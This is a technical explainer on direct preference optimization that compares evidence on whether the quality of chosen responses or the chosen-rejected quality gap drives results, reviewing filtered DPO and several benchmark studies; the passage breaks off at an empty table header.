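# Chosen-response quality and the chosen-rejected contrast in direct preference optimization

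## How DPO uses a preference pair, and why quality and gap are hard to separate

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train one model to score answers and then train another to write answers that score well. DPO omits the scoring model and trains the language model directly on preference pairs.

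A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, a chosen one that a person or a judging model preferred and a rejected one. For the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue", the chosen response might be four plain sentences about sunlight and air, and the rejected response might be a correct but unreadable paragraph about optics. The pair records only which response is better, so both may be excellent or both may be poor.

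Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses, so one would expect poor examples to teach it poor habits. DPO also trains the model away from a worse response, so it might teach something useful even when both responses in a pair are poor. Researchers disagree about how much of what the model learns comes from this contrast and how much from the quality of the chosen response.

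### Where the two responses come from

In the original recipe, developers sample both responses from the model they are about to train, and people mark the one they prefer. Responses from the model that DPO or SFT updates (the trained model) are on-policy, while those from other models or from people are off-policy.

Many public datasets are off-policy and use a language model as the judge. To build the UltraFeedback dataset, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions and drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The data for Tülu 3, an open family of models built on Llama 3, was made similarly. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), strong models wrote the answers, GPT-4o scored them, and the developers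 took the highest-scoring answer as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an on-policy version of the same idea. Its developers sample four responses to each prompt from their own SFT model, score them with a judge model, and pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Choosing the highest-scoring of N samples is called best-of-N. They also discard pairs in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to limit length bias.

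Geng and colleagues use no judge. In their main recipe, one small model writes every chosen response and an even smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one. They assume the larger model usually answers better. Two fixed models in these roles form a generator pair.

### What SFT and DPO do with a pair

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. These products are tiny, so people work with their logarithms, which might be around −120 for a paragraph.

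SFT on the chosen responses minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response (the "winner") and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The loss falls as the chosen responses become more probable, and it doesn't include the rejected response.

The DPO loss has both responses in it, and a second model:

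$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The rejected response is $y_l$ (the "loser"), and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the trained model close to the reference; *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.1. Each log-ratio is the shift in a response's log-probability since training began. If $s_w$ is the chosen response's shift and $s_l$ is the rejected response's, the loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta(s_w - s_l))$.

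The formula rests on the standard Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers one response to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is high reward with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the reference model. They show that, for the model that best meets this goal, the reward of a response equals $\beta$ times its log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting one response's reward from the other's cancels the prompt term and leaves the expression inside $\sigma$.

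Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which for DPO is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,k\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big], \qquad k=\sigma\big(\beta(s_l-s_w)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ of a quantity gives the direction of parameter change that increases it fastest. In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) split the bracket into one term that raises the log-probability of the chosen response and another that lowers that of the rejected response, both weighted by $k$. The gradient of the SFT loss, $-\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)]$, has only the chosen term, with a constant weight of 1 in place of $\beta k$.

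DPO pushes up the probability of the chosen response, as SFT does, but also pushes down the probability of the rejected one. If the two responses open with the same ten tokens, the pushes on those tokens cancel exactly, and the update comes entirely from the point where the responses diverge. SFT pushes up the whole chosen response, including any faults it shares with the rejected one.

The weight $k$ also changes during training. The table below shows this for one pair, with $\beta = 0.1$ and invented log-probabilities. The reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected response −110, so the rejected response is more likely at the start of training.

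| Situation | Log-prob. of chosen | Log-prob. of rejected | $s_w$ | $s_l$ | $\beta(s_w-s_l)$ | Loss | Weight $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −120 | −110 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | −118 | −118 | +2 | −8 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Both down, rejected further | −125 | −125 | −5 | −15 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Moved the wrong way | −123 | −108 | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.62 |

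The weight shrinks as the model favours the chosen response more strongly over the rejected one, and grows when the model ranks them the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weight can cause the model to degenerate. The two middle rows have the same loss, although the chosen response gained probability in one and lost it in the other. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes more generally that both responses can lose probability while their ratio shifts toward the chosen one. When the chosen response loses probability in this way, the effect is called likelihood displacement.

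The first row matters most for the question of quality. The trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, so every pair starts with a loss of 0.693 and a weight of one half, whether it contrasts an excellent answer with a terrible one or two mediocre answers that hardly differ. The loss has no term for how good either response is. Quality can affect the result only through the texts themselves, so experimenters need external scores to study its effect.

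### Three quantities, only two of them free

Suppose that every response has a quality score. Call the chosen response's score $c$ and the rejected response's score $r$. The quality gap is then

$$g = c - r$$

A preference pair can be described by the quality of the chosen response, the quality of the rejected response, and the gap between them (some papers call it the delta or the margin). Any two of these numbers determine the third, so an experimenter can't change one without changing another. Each of the three possible experiments therefore holds one number fixed and changes the other two.

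One design fixes the rejected responses and improves the chosen ones. With invented scores out of ten:

| $c$ | $r$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 |

From this, a developer can learn whether better chosen responses are worth paying for, given the rejected responses already at hand, but not why they help, because the gap has also tripled. Chosen quality and the gap rise together in real data too. In one series of datasets that Pan and colleagues built from UltraFeedback, the mean score of the chosen responses rises from −4.90 to −0.93 while that of the rejected responses stays at −8.54, so the mean gap grows from 3.64 to 7.61.

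Another design fixes the gap and moves the whole pair up the scale:

| $c$ | $r$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |

Improving the chosen and rejected responses by the same amount tests whether their overall quality matters when the gap between them is fixed. If the trained model improves, a wider gap can't be the cause, but the better rejected responses could be. A model may learn more from rejecting a response that is almost good enough than from rejecting nonsense.

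The remaining design fixes the chosen responses and makes the rejected ones worse:

| $c$ | $r$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 |

Keeping the chosen response fixed and making the rejected response worse shows whether a stronger contrast helps. In this setup, widening the gap is the same change as making the rejected response worse, so no analysis of the results can separate their effects.

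To compare the designs, assume that the trained model's final performance is a constant plus $a\,c + b\,g$, where $c$ is chosen quality, $r$ is rejected quality, and $g = c - r$ is the gap. Then $a$ is the effect of one point of chosen quality at a constant gap, and $b$ is the effect of one point of gap at constant chosen quality. Raising $c by one point therefore adds $a + b$ if $r$ is fixed and $a$ if $g$ is fixed, while widening the gap by one point with $c$ fixed adds $b$. Substituting $c - r$ for $g$ gives $(a+b)\,c - b\,r$, so a researcher who finds that rejected quality hardly matters and one who finds that the gap hardly matters at constant chosen quality have both found a small $b$.

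Real effects are unlikely to be linear. A wider gap may help only up to some point, or may help more when the chosen responses are weak. If so, two experiments over different ranges of $c$ and $g$ can reach different conclusions without either containing a mistake.

### What a quality score measures

Pan and colleagues score responses with a reward model, which is trained on comparisons to give preferred responses higher scores. Its scores on UltraFeedback responses range from −24.5 to 21.0. Geng and colleagues have GPT-4o grade responses from 1 to 5. The two scales share no unit, so a gap of 0.5 on one has no fixed equivalent on the other.

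The zero point of a reward model is also arbitrary. Under the Bradley–Terry model, scores of 5 and 3 imply that a judge prefers the higher-scoring response 88% of the time, and so do scores of 105 and 103. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading a raw reward score as an absolute utility. This complicates claims about chosen quality, because comparisons determine the gap between responses to a prompt but not the level of their scores. When two datasets use the same prompts, however, the arbitrary amounts cancel from the difference between their average chosen scores, so we can still tell whether one set of chosen responses outscores the other.

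Pan and colleagues concede that the reward model's scores are imperfect. They defend using them because the reward model and a language-model judge ranked responses differently, and DPO gave better results on data selected with the reward model. That is a fair reason to sort responses by score, but it does not show that an increase from −5 to −3 reflects as large a gain in quality as an increase from −3 to −1.

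*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) separates the generator-level gap, the difference in capability between the two models that wrote the responses, from the sample-level gap within a particular pair. Sample-level gaps can differ greatly even among pairs from the same two models, and an average hides this variation. Some gaps are even negative. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that in 20–30% of the pairs in popular datasets, a reward model scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one.

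In this literature, a "high quality" response can mean one that rates high on the scorer's scale or one that is better than what the model being trained would write itself. A good part of the confusion comes from mixing these two meanings. Imitating a chosen response that scores 7 out of 10 could improve a model whose answers usually score 5, but it could make a model whose answers usually score 8 worse.

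Geng and colleagues define a weak pair relative to the trained model. A chosen response has low utility if it is no better than what the model can already produce, so that SFT on it hurts or at best does nothing. GPT-4o gives the chosen responses in one of their datasets a fairly good average score of 3.98 out of 5, but the model that wrote them performs about as well as the trained model on a set of eleven benchmarks. Morimura and colleagues check each pair individually. They have the trained model answer the prompt, score its answer and the chosen response with a reward model, and treat the chosen response as low-quality if the trained model's answer scores higher. The result for a given pair can change as the model improves.

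### The benchmarks and the two claims

Five benchmarks recur in the experiments. Length-Controlled AlpacaEval 2 (LC-AE2) tests a model on 805 open-ended instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers with a baseline's, and a regression then estimates what the win rate would be if both sides' answers were equally long (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024). IFEval has about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, 2023). MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). GSM8K is a set of 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). TruthfulQA has 817 questions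 designed to elicit common misconceptions (Lin, Hilton and Evans, *TruthfulQA*, 2021).

Of the five, LC-AE2 is the most similar to the quality scores because it also relies on a model's judgement of whole answers. Data selected by a reward model may lead to good LC-AE2 results partly because the reward model and the LC-AE2 judge tend to favor similar answers.

Researchers disagree about what a preference pair contributes. Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines the outcome of DPO, while the quality of the rejected responses matters comparatively little. They hold that a larger gap between the two helps mainly because it tends to come with better chosen responses. Geng and colleagues argue that the gap can be enough, so a model can improve from pairs in which neither response is better than its own, as long as the chosen response beats the rejected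 one in some informative respect.

In the algebra above, Pan and colleagues claim that $a$ is large compared with $b$, and Geng and colleagues claim that $b$ stays positive even when $c$ is no higher than the trained model's own level. Both claims could be true, but the two groups disagree about how far a model can go beyond its data. Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect DPO to produce a model much better than its chosen responses, whereas Geng and colleagues define their hypothesis to include improvement beyond the chosen response.

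## Filtered DPO: dropping pairs whose chosen response the model can already beat

In 2024, before Pan and colleagues ran their experiments, Morimura and colleagues built a training method on the idea that weak chosen responses limit DPO. Their method, filtered DPO, drops a preference pair once the model being trained can write a better response than the chosen one. If Geng and colleagues are right that a model can learn from a pair of responses that are both worse than its own, this filter discards useful data.

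Morimura and colleagues study the quality of the responses rather than the accuracy of the labels. Even if every label in a dataset is correct, many of the chosen responses can be poor, for instance because their writers differ in skill or because a developer saved money by mixing human answers with generated ones.

### The algorithm

Filtered DPO needs a reward model, which ordinary DPO does without. The procedure runs as follows:

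1. Fine-tune the language model on demonstrations, as in the usual recipe.
2. Train a reward model on the same preference pairs that DPO will use.
3. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the data), have the current model write one answer to every remaining prompt. Score that answer and the chosen response with the reward model. If the model's answer scores higher, delete the pair for good.
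4. Run one epoch of DPO on the remaining pairs, then go back to step 3.

Filtered DPO uses the model's own answers only for comparison and never trains on them. A mistake by the reward model can therefore remove a good pair but can't add a bad answer to the data. The filter also ignores the rejected response, so it drops even a pair with a sharp, informative contrast if its chosen response scores lower than the model's own answer.

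The filter is stricter than a single check suggests, because it compares each chosen response with a new random answer from the model every epoch. A chosen response that beats 90% of the model's answers passes one check with probability 0.9, but passes ten with probability of only about 0.35, even if the model never improves. Consistent with this, Morimura and colleagues find that the dataset shrinks roughly exponentially. They allow filtered DPO twice as many epochs as DPO, and it still takes fewer training steps. On their largest model, a filtered DPO run took about 2.5 days, compared with 2.8 for plain DPO.

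### The argument for ignoring the rejected response

When data quality is uneven, DPO can do damage by lowering the probability of a good response that was rejected or by raising the probability of a poor response that was chosen. Morimura and colleagues think that only the second matters much. A language model has many good answers to a prompt, so making a few of them less likely leaves plenty. But raising the probability of a poor answer takes probability away from other answers, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one.

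They support this with a short derivation. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Assume that both have the same length $G$ and are orthogonal, meaning that a small step along one leaves the other response's log-probability unchanged. With learning rate $\alpha$, and $\beta$ and $k$ as in the DPO gradient above, one update on the pair changes the parameters by $\alpha\beta k\,(g_w - g_l)$. To a first approximation, the probabilities then change by

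$$\Delta\pi(y_w) \approx \alpha\beta k\,G^2\,\pi(y_w), \qquad \Delta\pi(y_l) \approx -\,\alpha\beta k\,G^2\,\pi(y_l)$$

The chosen response's probability thus moves $\delta = \pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$ times as far as the rejected response's. Morimura and colleagues add that $\delta$ generally exceeds 1 as training proceeds, and conclude that the chosen response's quality matters more than the rejected response's.

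The derivation is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than they want. Both log-probabilities move by the same amount, so the asymmetry comes entirely from which response was more probable to begin with. In the previous section's worked example, the reference model gave the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110, so $\delta$ is $e^{-10}$ and the rejected response's probability is about 22,000 times as sensitive as the chosen response's. DPO rewards an increase in $\delta$ relative to the reference model, but $\delta$ can increase without exceeding 1.

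Morimura and colleagues' test of the assumptions is also narrow. They had GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) write 16 continuations of "Let's talk about" and compared all 120 pairs. The gradients had nearly equal lengths and were nearly orthogonal. But the prompt leaves the subject open, so the continuations can be about unrelated things. The two responses in a preference pair answer the same question and may share whole phrases. Shared opening tokens contribute identical terms to both gradients, making them less orthogonal. Morimura and colleagues call the assumptions strong and ask for further tests.

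The sum-to-one argument also has a problem of scale, because doubling the probability of a paragraph from $e^{-120}$ takes practically nothing from any other answer. A poor chosen response does harm only if the model generalises from it and makes similar poor answers more likely. But if the model generalises in this way, lowering the probability of a good rejected response should also make similar good answers less likely, and it is no longer obvious that the model's diversity protects against this.

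Later theory gives a sounder basis for the worry about poor chosen responses. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) analyse a single gradient step, ignoring how an update to one response spreads to others. They show that a response gains probability when it wins more of its comparisons than the trained model currently implies. At the start of training the implied rate is one half, so a poor response that usually beats even poorer ones gains probability. Experiments are needed to tell whether this hurts more than the contrast helps.

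### Results on data of mixed quality

Morimura and colleagues ran their main experiments on Pythia, a family of open language models, at 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, an instruction dataset with 20,000 training examples. Instead of human judges, they used a large public reward model, which they call the gold reward model, to label the pairs and later grade the trained models. The filter used a smaller reward model trained on those labelled pairs.

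They built low-quality, high-quality and mixed datasets. For the low-quality dataset, the SFT model wrote two answers to each prompt, and the better one became the chosen response. For the high-quality dataset, it wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The best became the chosen response, and a random one of the other 15 became the rejected response. The mixed dataset took half its pairs from each of the other two, with no prompts shared between the halves.

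A preliminary experiment compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Over five runs with the 160M model, DPO did worse on the mixed data than on the high-quality data, while PPO did about equally well on both. PPO trains the language model on newly generated answers, so a poor chosen response never becomes a target. This fits the quality view, but the high-quality half of the data may also have been enough to train a good reward model. PPO's overall scores were no better than DPO's.

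With the 1.4B model, filtered DPO on the mixed data performed about as well as plain DPO on the high-quality data, and results with the 160M model were consistent with this. On the low-quality data alone, filtering improved the 160M model's performance by 4.10%, with a standard error of 1.87%. The gain is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real but could be quite small.

The filter can undo the mixing. In the first epoch, it compares the model's fresh answer with answers that practically the same model wrote. The fresh answer is therefore the best of three for about 33% of the low-quality pairs, and the best of 17 for about 6% of the high-quality ones. With an accurate reward model, the filter would delete those pairs.

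Morimura and colleagues also varied the filter, using the 160M model and the mixed data. To allow for errors in the reward model, they tried deleting a pair only if the model's answer beat the chosen response by some margin. Larger margins made the deletions more accurate but left more poor pairs in place. Performance was best with a margin of zero and generally fell as the margin grew. Making the model's answers less random to steady the comparisons didn't help either.

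Among reward models with 14, 70 and 160 million parameters, the smaller ones gave better results, although other researchers have found that larger reward models help. This is surprising if filtered DPO works by recognising poor chosen responses, because a more capable reward model should be better at that. Morimura and colleagues leave this for further analysis. They compare their method only with plain DPO, so it is also unclear how much of the gain would remain if one deleted the same number of pairs at random, or the pairs with the narrowest gaps.

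### Better chosen responses came with wider gaps

The comparison with narrow gaps matters because the datasets were built in a way that ties the two factors together: drawing more samples both improves the chosen response and widens the gap. If the scores of a model's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution, the better of two answers averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean and the worse 0.56 below, a gap of 1.13. The best of 16 averages 1.77 above the mean. Since all 16 together average zero, the other 15 must average −1.77/15, or −0.12, so the gap is 1.88.

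The gold scores that Morimura and colleagues report for their datasets follow this pattern closely:

| Pairs | Mean chosen score | Mean rejected score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model, best of 2 against the other | 0.56 | −0.56 | 1.13 |
| Normal model, best of 16 against a random other | 1.77 | −0.12 | 1.88 |
| 160M model, low quality | −2.15 | −3.18 | 1.03 |
| 160M model, high quality | −0.95 | −2.79 | 1.84 |
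| 1.4B model, low quality | −0.24 | −1.48 | 1.24 |
| 1.4B model, high quality | 1.22 | −1.00 | 2.22 |

The gap between chosen and rejected scores grows by 67% if scores are normally distributed and by 78–79% in the real data, where the best of 16 answers scores somewhat higher than a normal distribution predicts. For the 160M model, the chosen score is 1.20 points higher in the high-quality dataset than in the low-quality one, but the rejected score is only 0.39 points higher, so the gap is 0.81 points wider. In the notation of the previous section, the change in performance is $1.20a + 0.81b$. Either a large effect of chosen quality or a large effect of the gap could produce this change.

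Filtering has the same ambiguity, even within the low-quality data. Under the normal model, the average gap in a best-of-2 pair is 0.53 standard deviations when the chosen response lies one standard deviation below the mean, and 1.29 when it lies one standard deviation above. A filter that deletes weak chosen responses therefore mostly deletes pairs with narrow gaps. The AlpacaFarm results would look much the same if filtered DPO worked by keeping the pairs with the clearest contrasts.

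### The Anthropic HH experiments

Further experiments on Anthropic HH, a dialogue dataset with one part on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, partly avoid this problem. Morimura and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the chosen responses, then trained it on a mixture of pairs. A quarter of the pairs came from the dataset. The fine-tuned model generated the responses in the rest, and the gold reward model labeled them. They repeated the experiment with half the pairs from the dataset. The table gives means and standard errors over three runs. Gold reward is measured relative to the SFT model's, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the SFT model's.

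| Data | Original pairs | Gold reward, DPO | Gold reward, filtered | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 25% | 1.42 ± 0.08 | 1.94 ± 0.02 | 54.3% | 62.8% |
| Helpful | 50% | 1.72 ± 0.03 | 1.85 ± 0.05 | 57.5% | 60.2% |
| Harmless | 25% | 2.66 ± 0.12 | 3.20 ± 0.06 | 89.1% | 94.4% |
| Harmless | 50% | 2.74 ± 0.07 | 3.23 ± 0.01 | 85.6% | 95.5% |

Filtered DPO does better in every row and on both measures. The GPT-4o result is useful because the gold reward model had also labelled the data, so its grades alone might have reflected its own biases. In a small blind test, two people compared answers to 50 prompts from each part and preferred the filtered model's answer in 66% of helpfulness judgements and 60% of harmlessness judgements.

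On the helpful data, the original pairs have better chosen responses than the generated ones (a mean gold score of −0.29 against −0.61) but a slightly narrower gap between chosen and rejected responses (1.26 against 1.32). When the share of original pairs increases from 25% to 50%, plain DPO's gold reward rises from 1.42 to 1.72, while the average gap hardly changes. This is decent evidence that something other than the gap affects the reward. It may be the better chosen responses, but it could also be the original pairs' better rejected responses or their different source.

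The pattern doesn't hold in the harmless data. The original chosen responses there are better by a full point and have somewhat wider gaps, yet doubling their share raises plain DPO's gold reward by less than its standard error and lowers its win rate. So even with the gap roughly controlled for, only one of the two datasets supports the case for chosen quality. Within each source, the filter probably still favours wide gaps.

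### Later filters on larger models

Morimura and colleagues leave testing filtered DPO on larger models to future work. The evidence at around eight billion parameters comes from related filters, which mostly apply a fixed score threshold and don't check whether the trained model can beat the chosen response.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such a threshold in *AIR* on the 8B SFT version of Tülu 3, using a language model to score each response from 0 to 9. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave an average over six benchmarks that was 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. Both sets had the same distribution of gaps between chosen and rejected scores, so the gap does not explain the difference. The advantage of good chosen responses also appears here on a much larger model than Pythia.

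That figure compares good data with bad, but a developer would start with ordinary data. When He and colleagues added their improvements one at a time to a set of 14,000 pairs, requiring higher scores raised the benchmark average from 42.60 to 43.96. The SFT model scored 34.03 before DPO and 40.37 after plain DPO, so the filter's own contribution was useful but modest.

He and colleagues also found a case where high-scoring chosen responses did not help. They took every chosen response from other models and every rejected response from the trained model. The average over three benchmarks was 15.88, compared with 29.39 when chosen and rejected responses each came from both sources. The SFT model averages about 16.9 on the same benchmarks, so DPO made it slightly worse. They suspect that the model learns to identify the source of a response and then suppresses its own style. Keeping only chosen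 responses that beat the trained model risks the same problem, since those responses may come mostly from stronger models. In the Anthropic HH experiments, both responses in a pair had the same origin, so the model could not tell them apart by source.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) gives contrary evidence from a smaller experiment, which compared 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which both responses had the same high score with 2,000 in which both had the same low score. After DPO, Llama 3 8B reached an LC-AE2 win rate of 2.68% with the high-scoring pairs and 2.88% with the low-scoring ones, while Mistral 7B reached 4.20% and 3.27%. The paper concludes that absolute quality matters much less than the difference in scores. But when the scores are equal, the label on each pair is close to arbitrary, and all four models ended up near the bottom of the scale. If good chosen responses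 help only when there is a real contrast to learn from, this experiment would not detect the benefit.

The filter in *When Data is the Algorithm* covers more models. Its developers pooled five public datasets and kept pairs that had well-written prompts and whose chosen response scored higher than the rejected one on a reward model. The chosen response's reward also had to exceed the 25th percentile of its dataset, or the 80th for a dataset of programming problems. An 8B Llama model trained on the resulting 170,000 pairs averaged 54.16 over 14 benchmarks, barely above the 53.96 it averaged with the much larger Tülu 3 data. Scores for instruction-following and coding fell, apparently because the filter had removed too many examples of useful tasks.

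They then put back 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, requiring only that the chosen response outscore the rejected one. They also added 3,000 pairs with high rewards but average prompts. The Llama average rose to 56.04, so most of the improvement came after they loosened the filter. The final mixture beat the Tülu 3 data on all eight models they tried, from 1B to 8B parameters, whereas the strictly filtered version had lost on two of them. A chosen response with a middling score may be the only example in the data of how to do a certain kind of task.

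Filtered DPO also ignores the rejected response, which Morimura and colleagues list as a limitation. Experiments in *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) suggest that this hurts results. The researchers sorted the answers to each prompt into seven reward levels and built 21 datasets, one for every pair of levels. They found it critical to choose the rejected response from about two standard deviations below the mean reward. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), which covers models that work with images, requires the chosen response to be basically correct, the rejected one to have definite flaws, and the gap between them to exceed a minimum. For each instruction, the developers keep the four qualifying pairs with the widest gaps.

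## Varying chosen quality and gap separately

Filtering improved the chosen responses and widened the gap at the same time. Pan and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) built preference datasets that vary the two separately. They conclude that better chosen responses help regardless of the quality of the rejected ones. Their results support a large effect of chosen quality on LC-AE2 but are much more mixed on the other benchmarks.

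### Five responses to each prompt

The trained model in all their experiments is the 8B SFT version of Tülu 3, which He and colleagues also used. Pan and colleagues took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and left out any prompt the model had already seen during SFT. To get a wide range of quality, they pooled the original UltraFeedback responses with those in the Tülu 3 version of the dataset and added responses from Mistral models. A Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters scored them all. For each prompt, they then sorted five responses into tiers, with these mean scores:

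| Prompts | Best | High | Medium | Low | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | −0.93 | −3.22 | −4.18 | −4.90 | −8.54 |
| Open Assistant 2 | −3.00 | −4.80 | −5.32 | −7.01 | −8.03 |

The tiers are unevenly spaced. On UltraFeedback, the high, medium and low tiers are within 1.7 points of each other, while the worst tier is 3.6 points below the low one.

Each benchmark result is an average over three training runs with different random seeds, reported without a standard error. A win rate near 30% on the 805 prompts of LC-AE2 has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, and extra training runs don't reduce it because the prompts stay the same. Comparing two models on the same prompts cancels part of this error, but a difference of about a point on LC-AE2 could easily be noise.

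### Changing one side of the pair

Pan and colleagues first kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected response, then kept the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen response. These are the UltraFeedback results:

| Chosen | Rejected | LC-AE2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (SFT model) | (SFT model) | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
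| Best | High | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

When the worst response is always rejected, raising chosen quality by 3.97 points increases LC-AE2 by 10.7 points, from 25.8 to 36.5, so $a+b$ is about 2.7 in the notation introduced earlier. When the best response is always chosen, lowering rejected quality by 5.32 points increases LC-AE2 by only 2.9 points, from 33.6 to 36.5, so $b$ is about 0.55 and $a$ is about 2.15.

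Pan and colleagues tested two datasets on five benchmarks, and the best chosen responses gave the highest score in all ten series of results. They describe the improvement with better chosen responses as universal across the benchmarks, but five of the series dip at some step, by at most 0.7 points. For example, with UltraFeedback, scores on GSM8K and IFEval both fall when the chosen responses improve from low to medium quality.

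They also find no monotonic trend when the rejected response changes. That is true of Open Assistant 2, but on UltraFeedback, scores on LC-AE2, MMLU and IFEval all rise at every step as the rejected response gets worse. Improving the chosen response on UltraFeedback also steadily raises scores on three of the five benchmarks, so the trend there is no more regular for chosen quality than for rejected quality.

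Whether the chosen or the rejected response has the larger effect depends on the benchmark. Going from the low to the best tier of chosen responses adds 6.1 points on TruthfulQA and 3.4 on MMLU, while going from the high to the worst tier of rejected responses adds 3.5 and 2.3. On IFEval and GSM8K, changing the rejected response makes slightly more difference than changing the chosen one (1.4 points on each, compared with 0.9 and 1.1).

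Two rows of the table compare the effect of better chosen responses with that of a wider gap. Pairs of best and high responses have excellent chosen responses and a mean gap of 2.29. Pairs of high and worst responses have chosen responses that score 2.29 points lower, but a gap of 5.32. Training on the best-high pairs gives a score 2.7 points higher on LC-AE2, while training on the high-worst pairs gives scores 0.5 to 2.6 points higher on the other four benchmarks. Most of these differences are small, but the 1.2-point difference on MMLU is hard to attribute to sampling error because that test has about 14,000 questions.

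The results on Open Assistant 2 support the quality view more strongly. LC-AE2 rises from 15.2 to 20.9 with better chosen responses, but only varies between 19.2 and 20.9 with different rejected ones. In the same head-to-head comparison, better chosen responses lead to higher scores on four of the five benchmarks. Every model trained on this dataset scores below the SFT model's 74.3 on IFEval. When the worst response is always the rejected one, the drop shrinks from 7.8 points with low-tier chosen responses to 2.0 with the best.

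### Holding the gap still

In these comparisons, a better chosen response always comes with a wider gap, so Pan and colleagues built six more datasets from the original UltraFeedback responses. In the dataset names, LG and SG mean a large and a small gap, and HQ and LQ mean high and low chosen quality. The two datasets marked "inv" recombine chosen and rejected responses from the other datasets. LG-HQ-inv pairs the chosen responses from LG-HQ with the rejected responses from SG-HQ, and SG-HQ-inv pairs the chosen responses from SG-HQ with the rejected responses from SG-LQ.

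| Dataset | Chosen score | Rejected score | Gap | LC-AE2 | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
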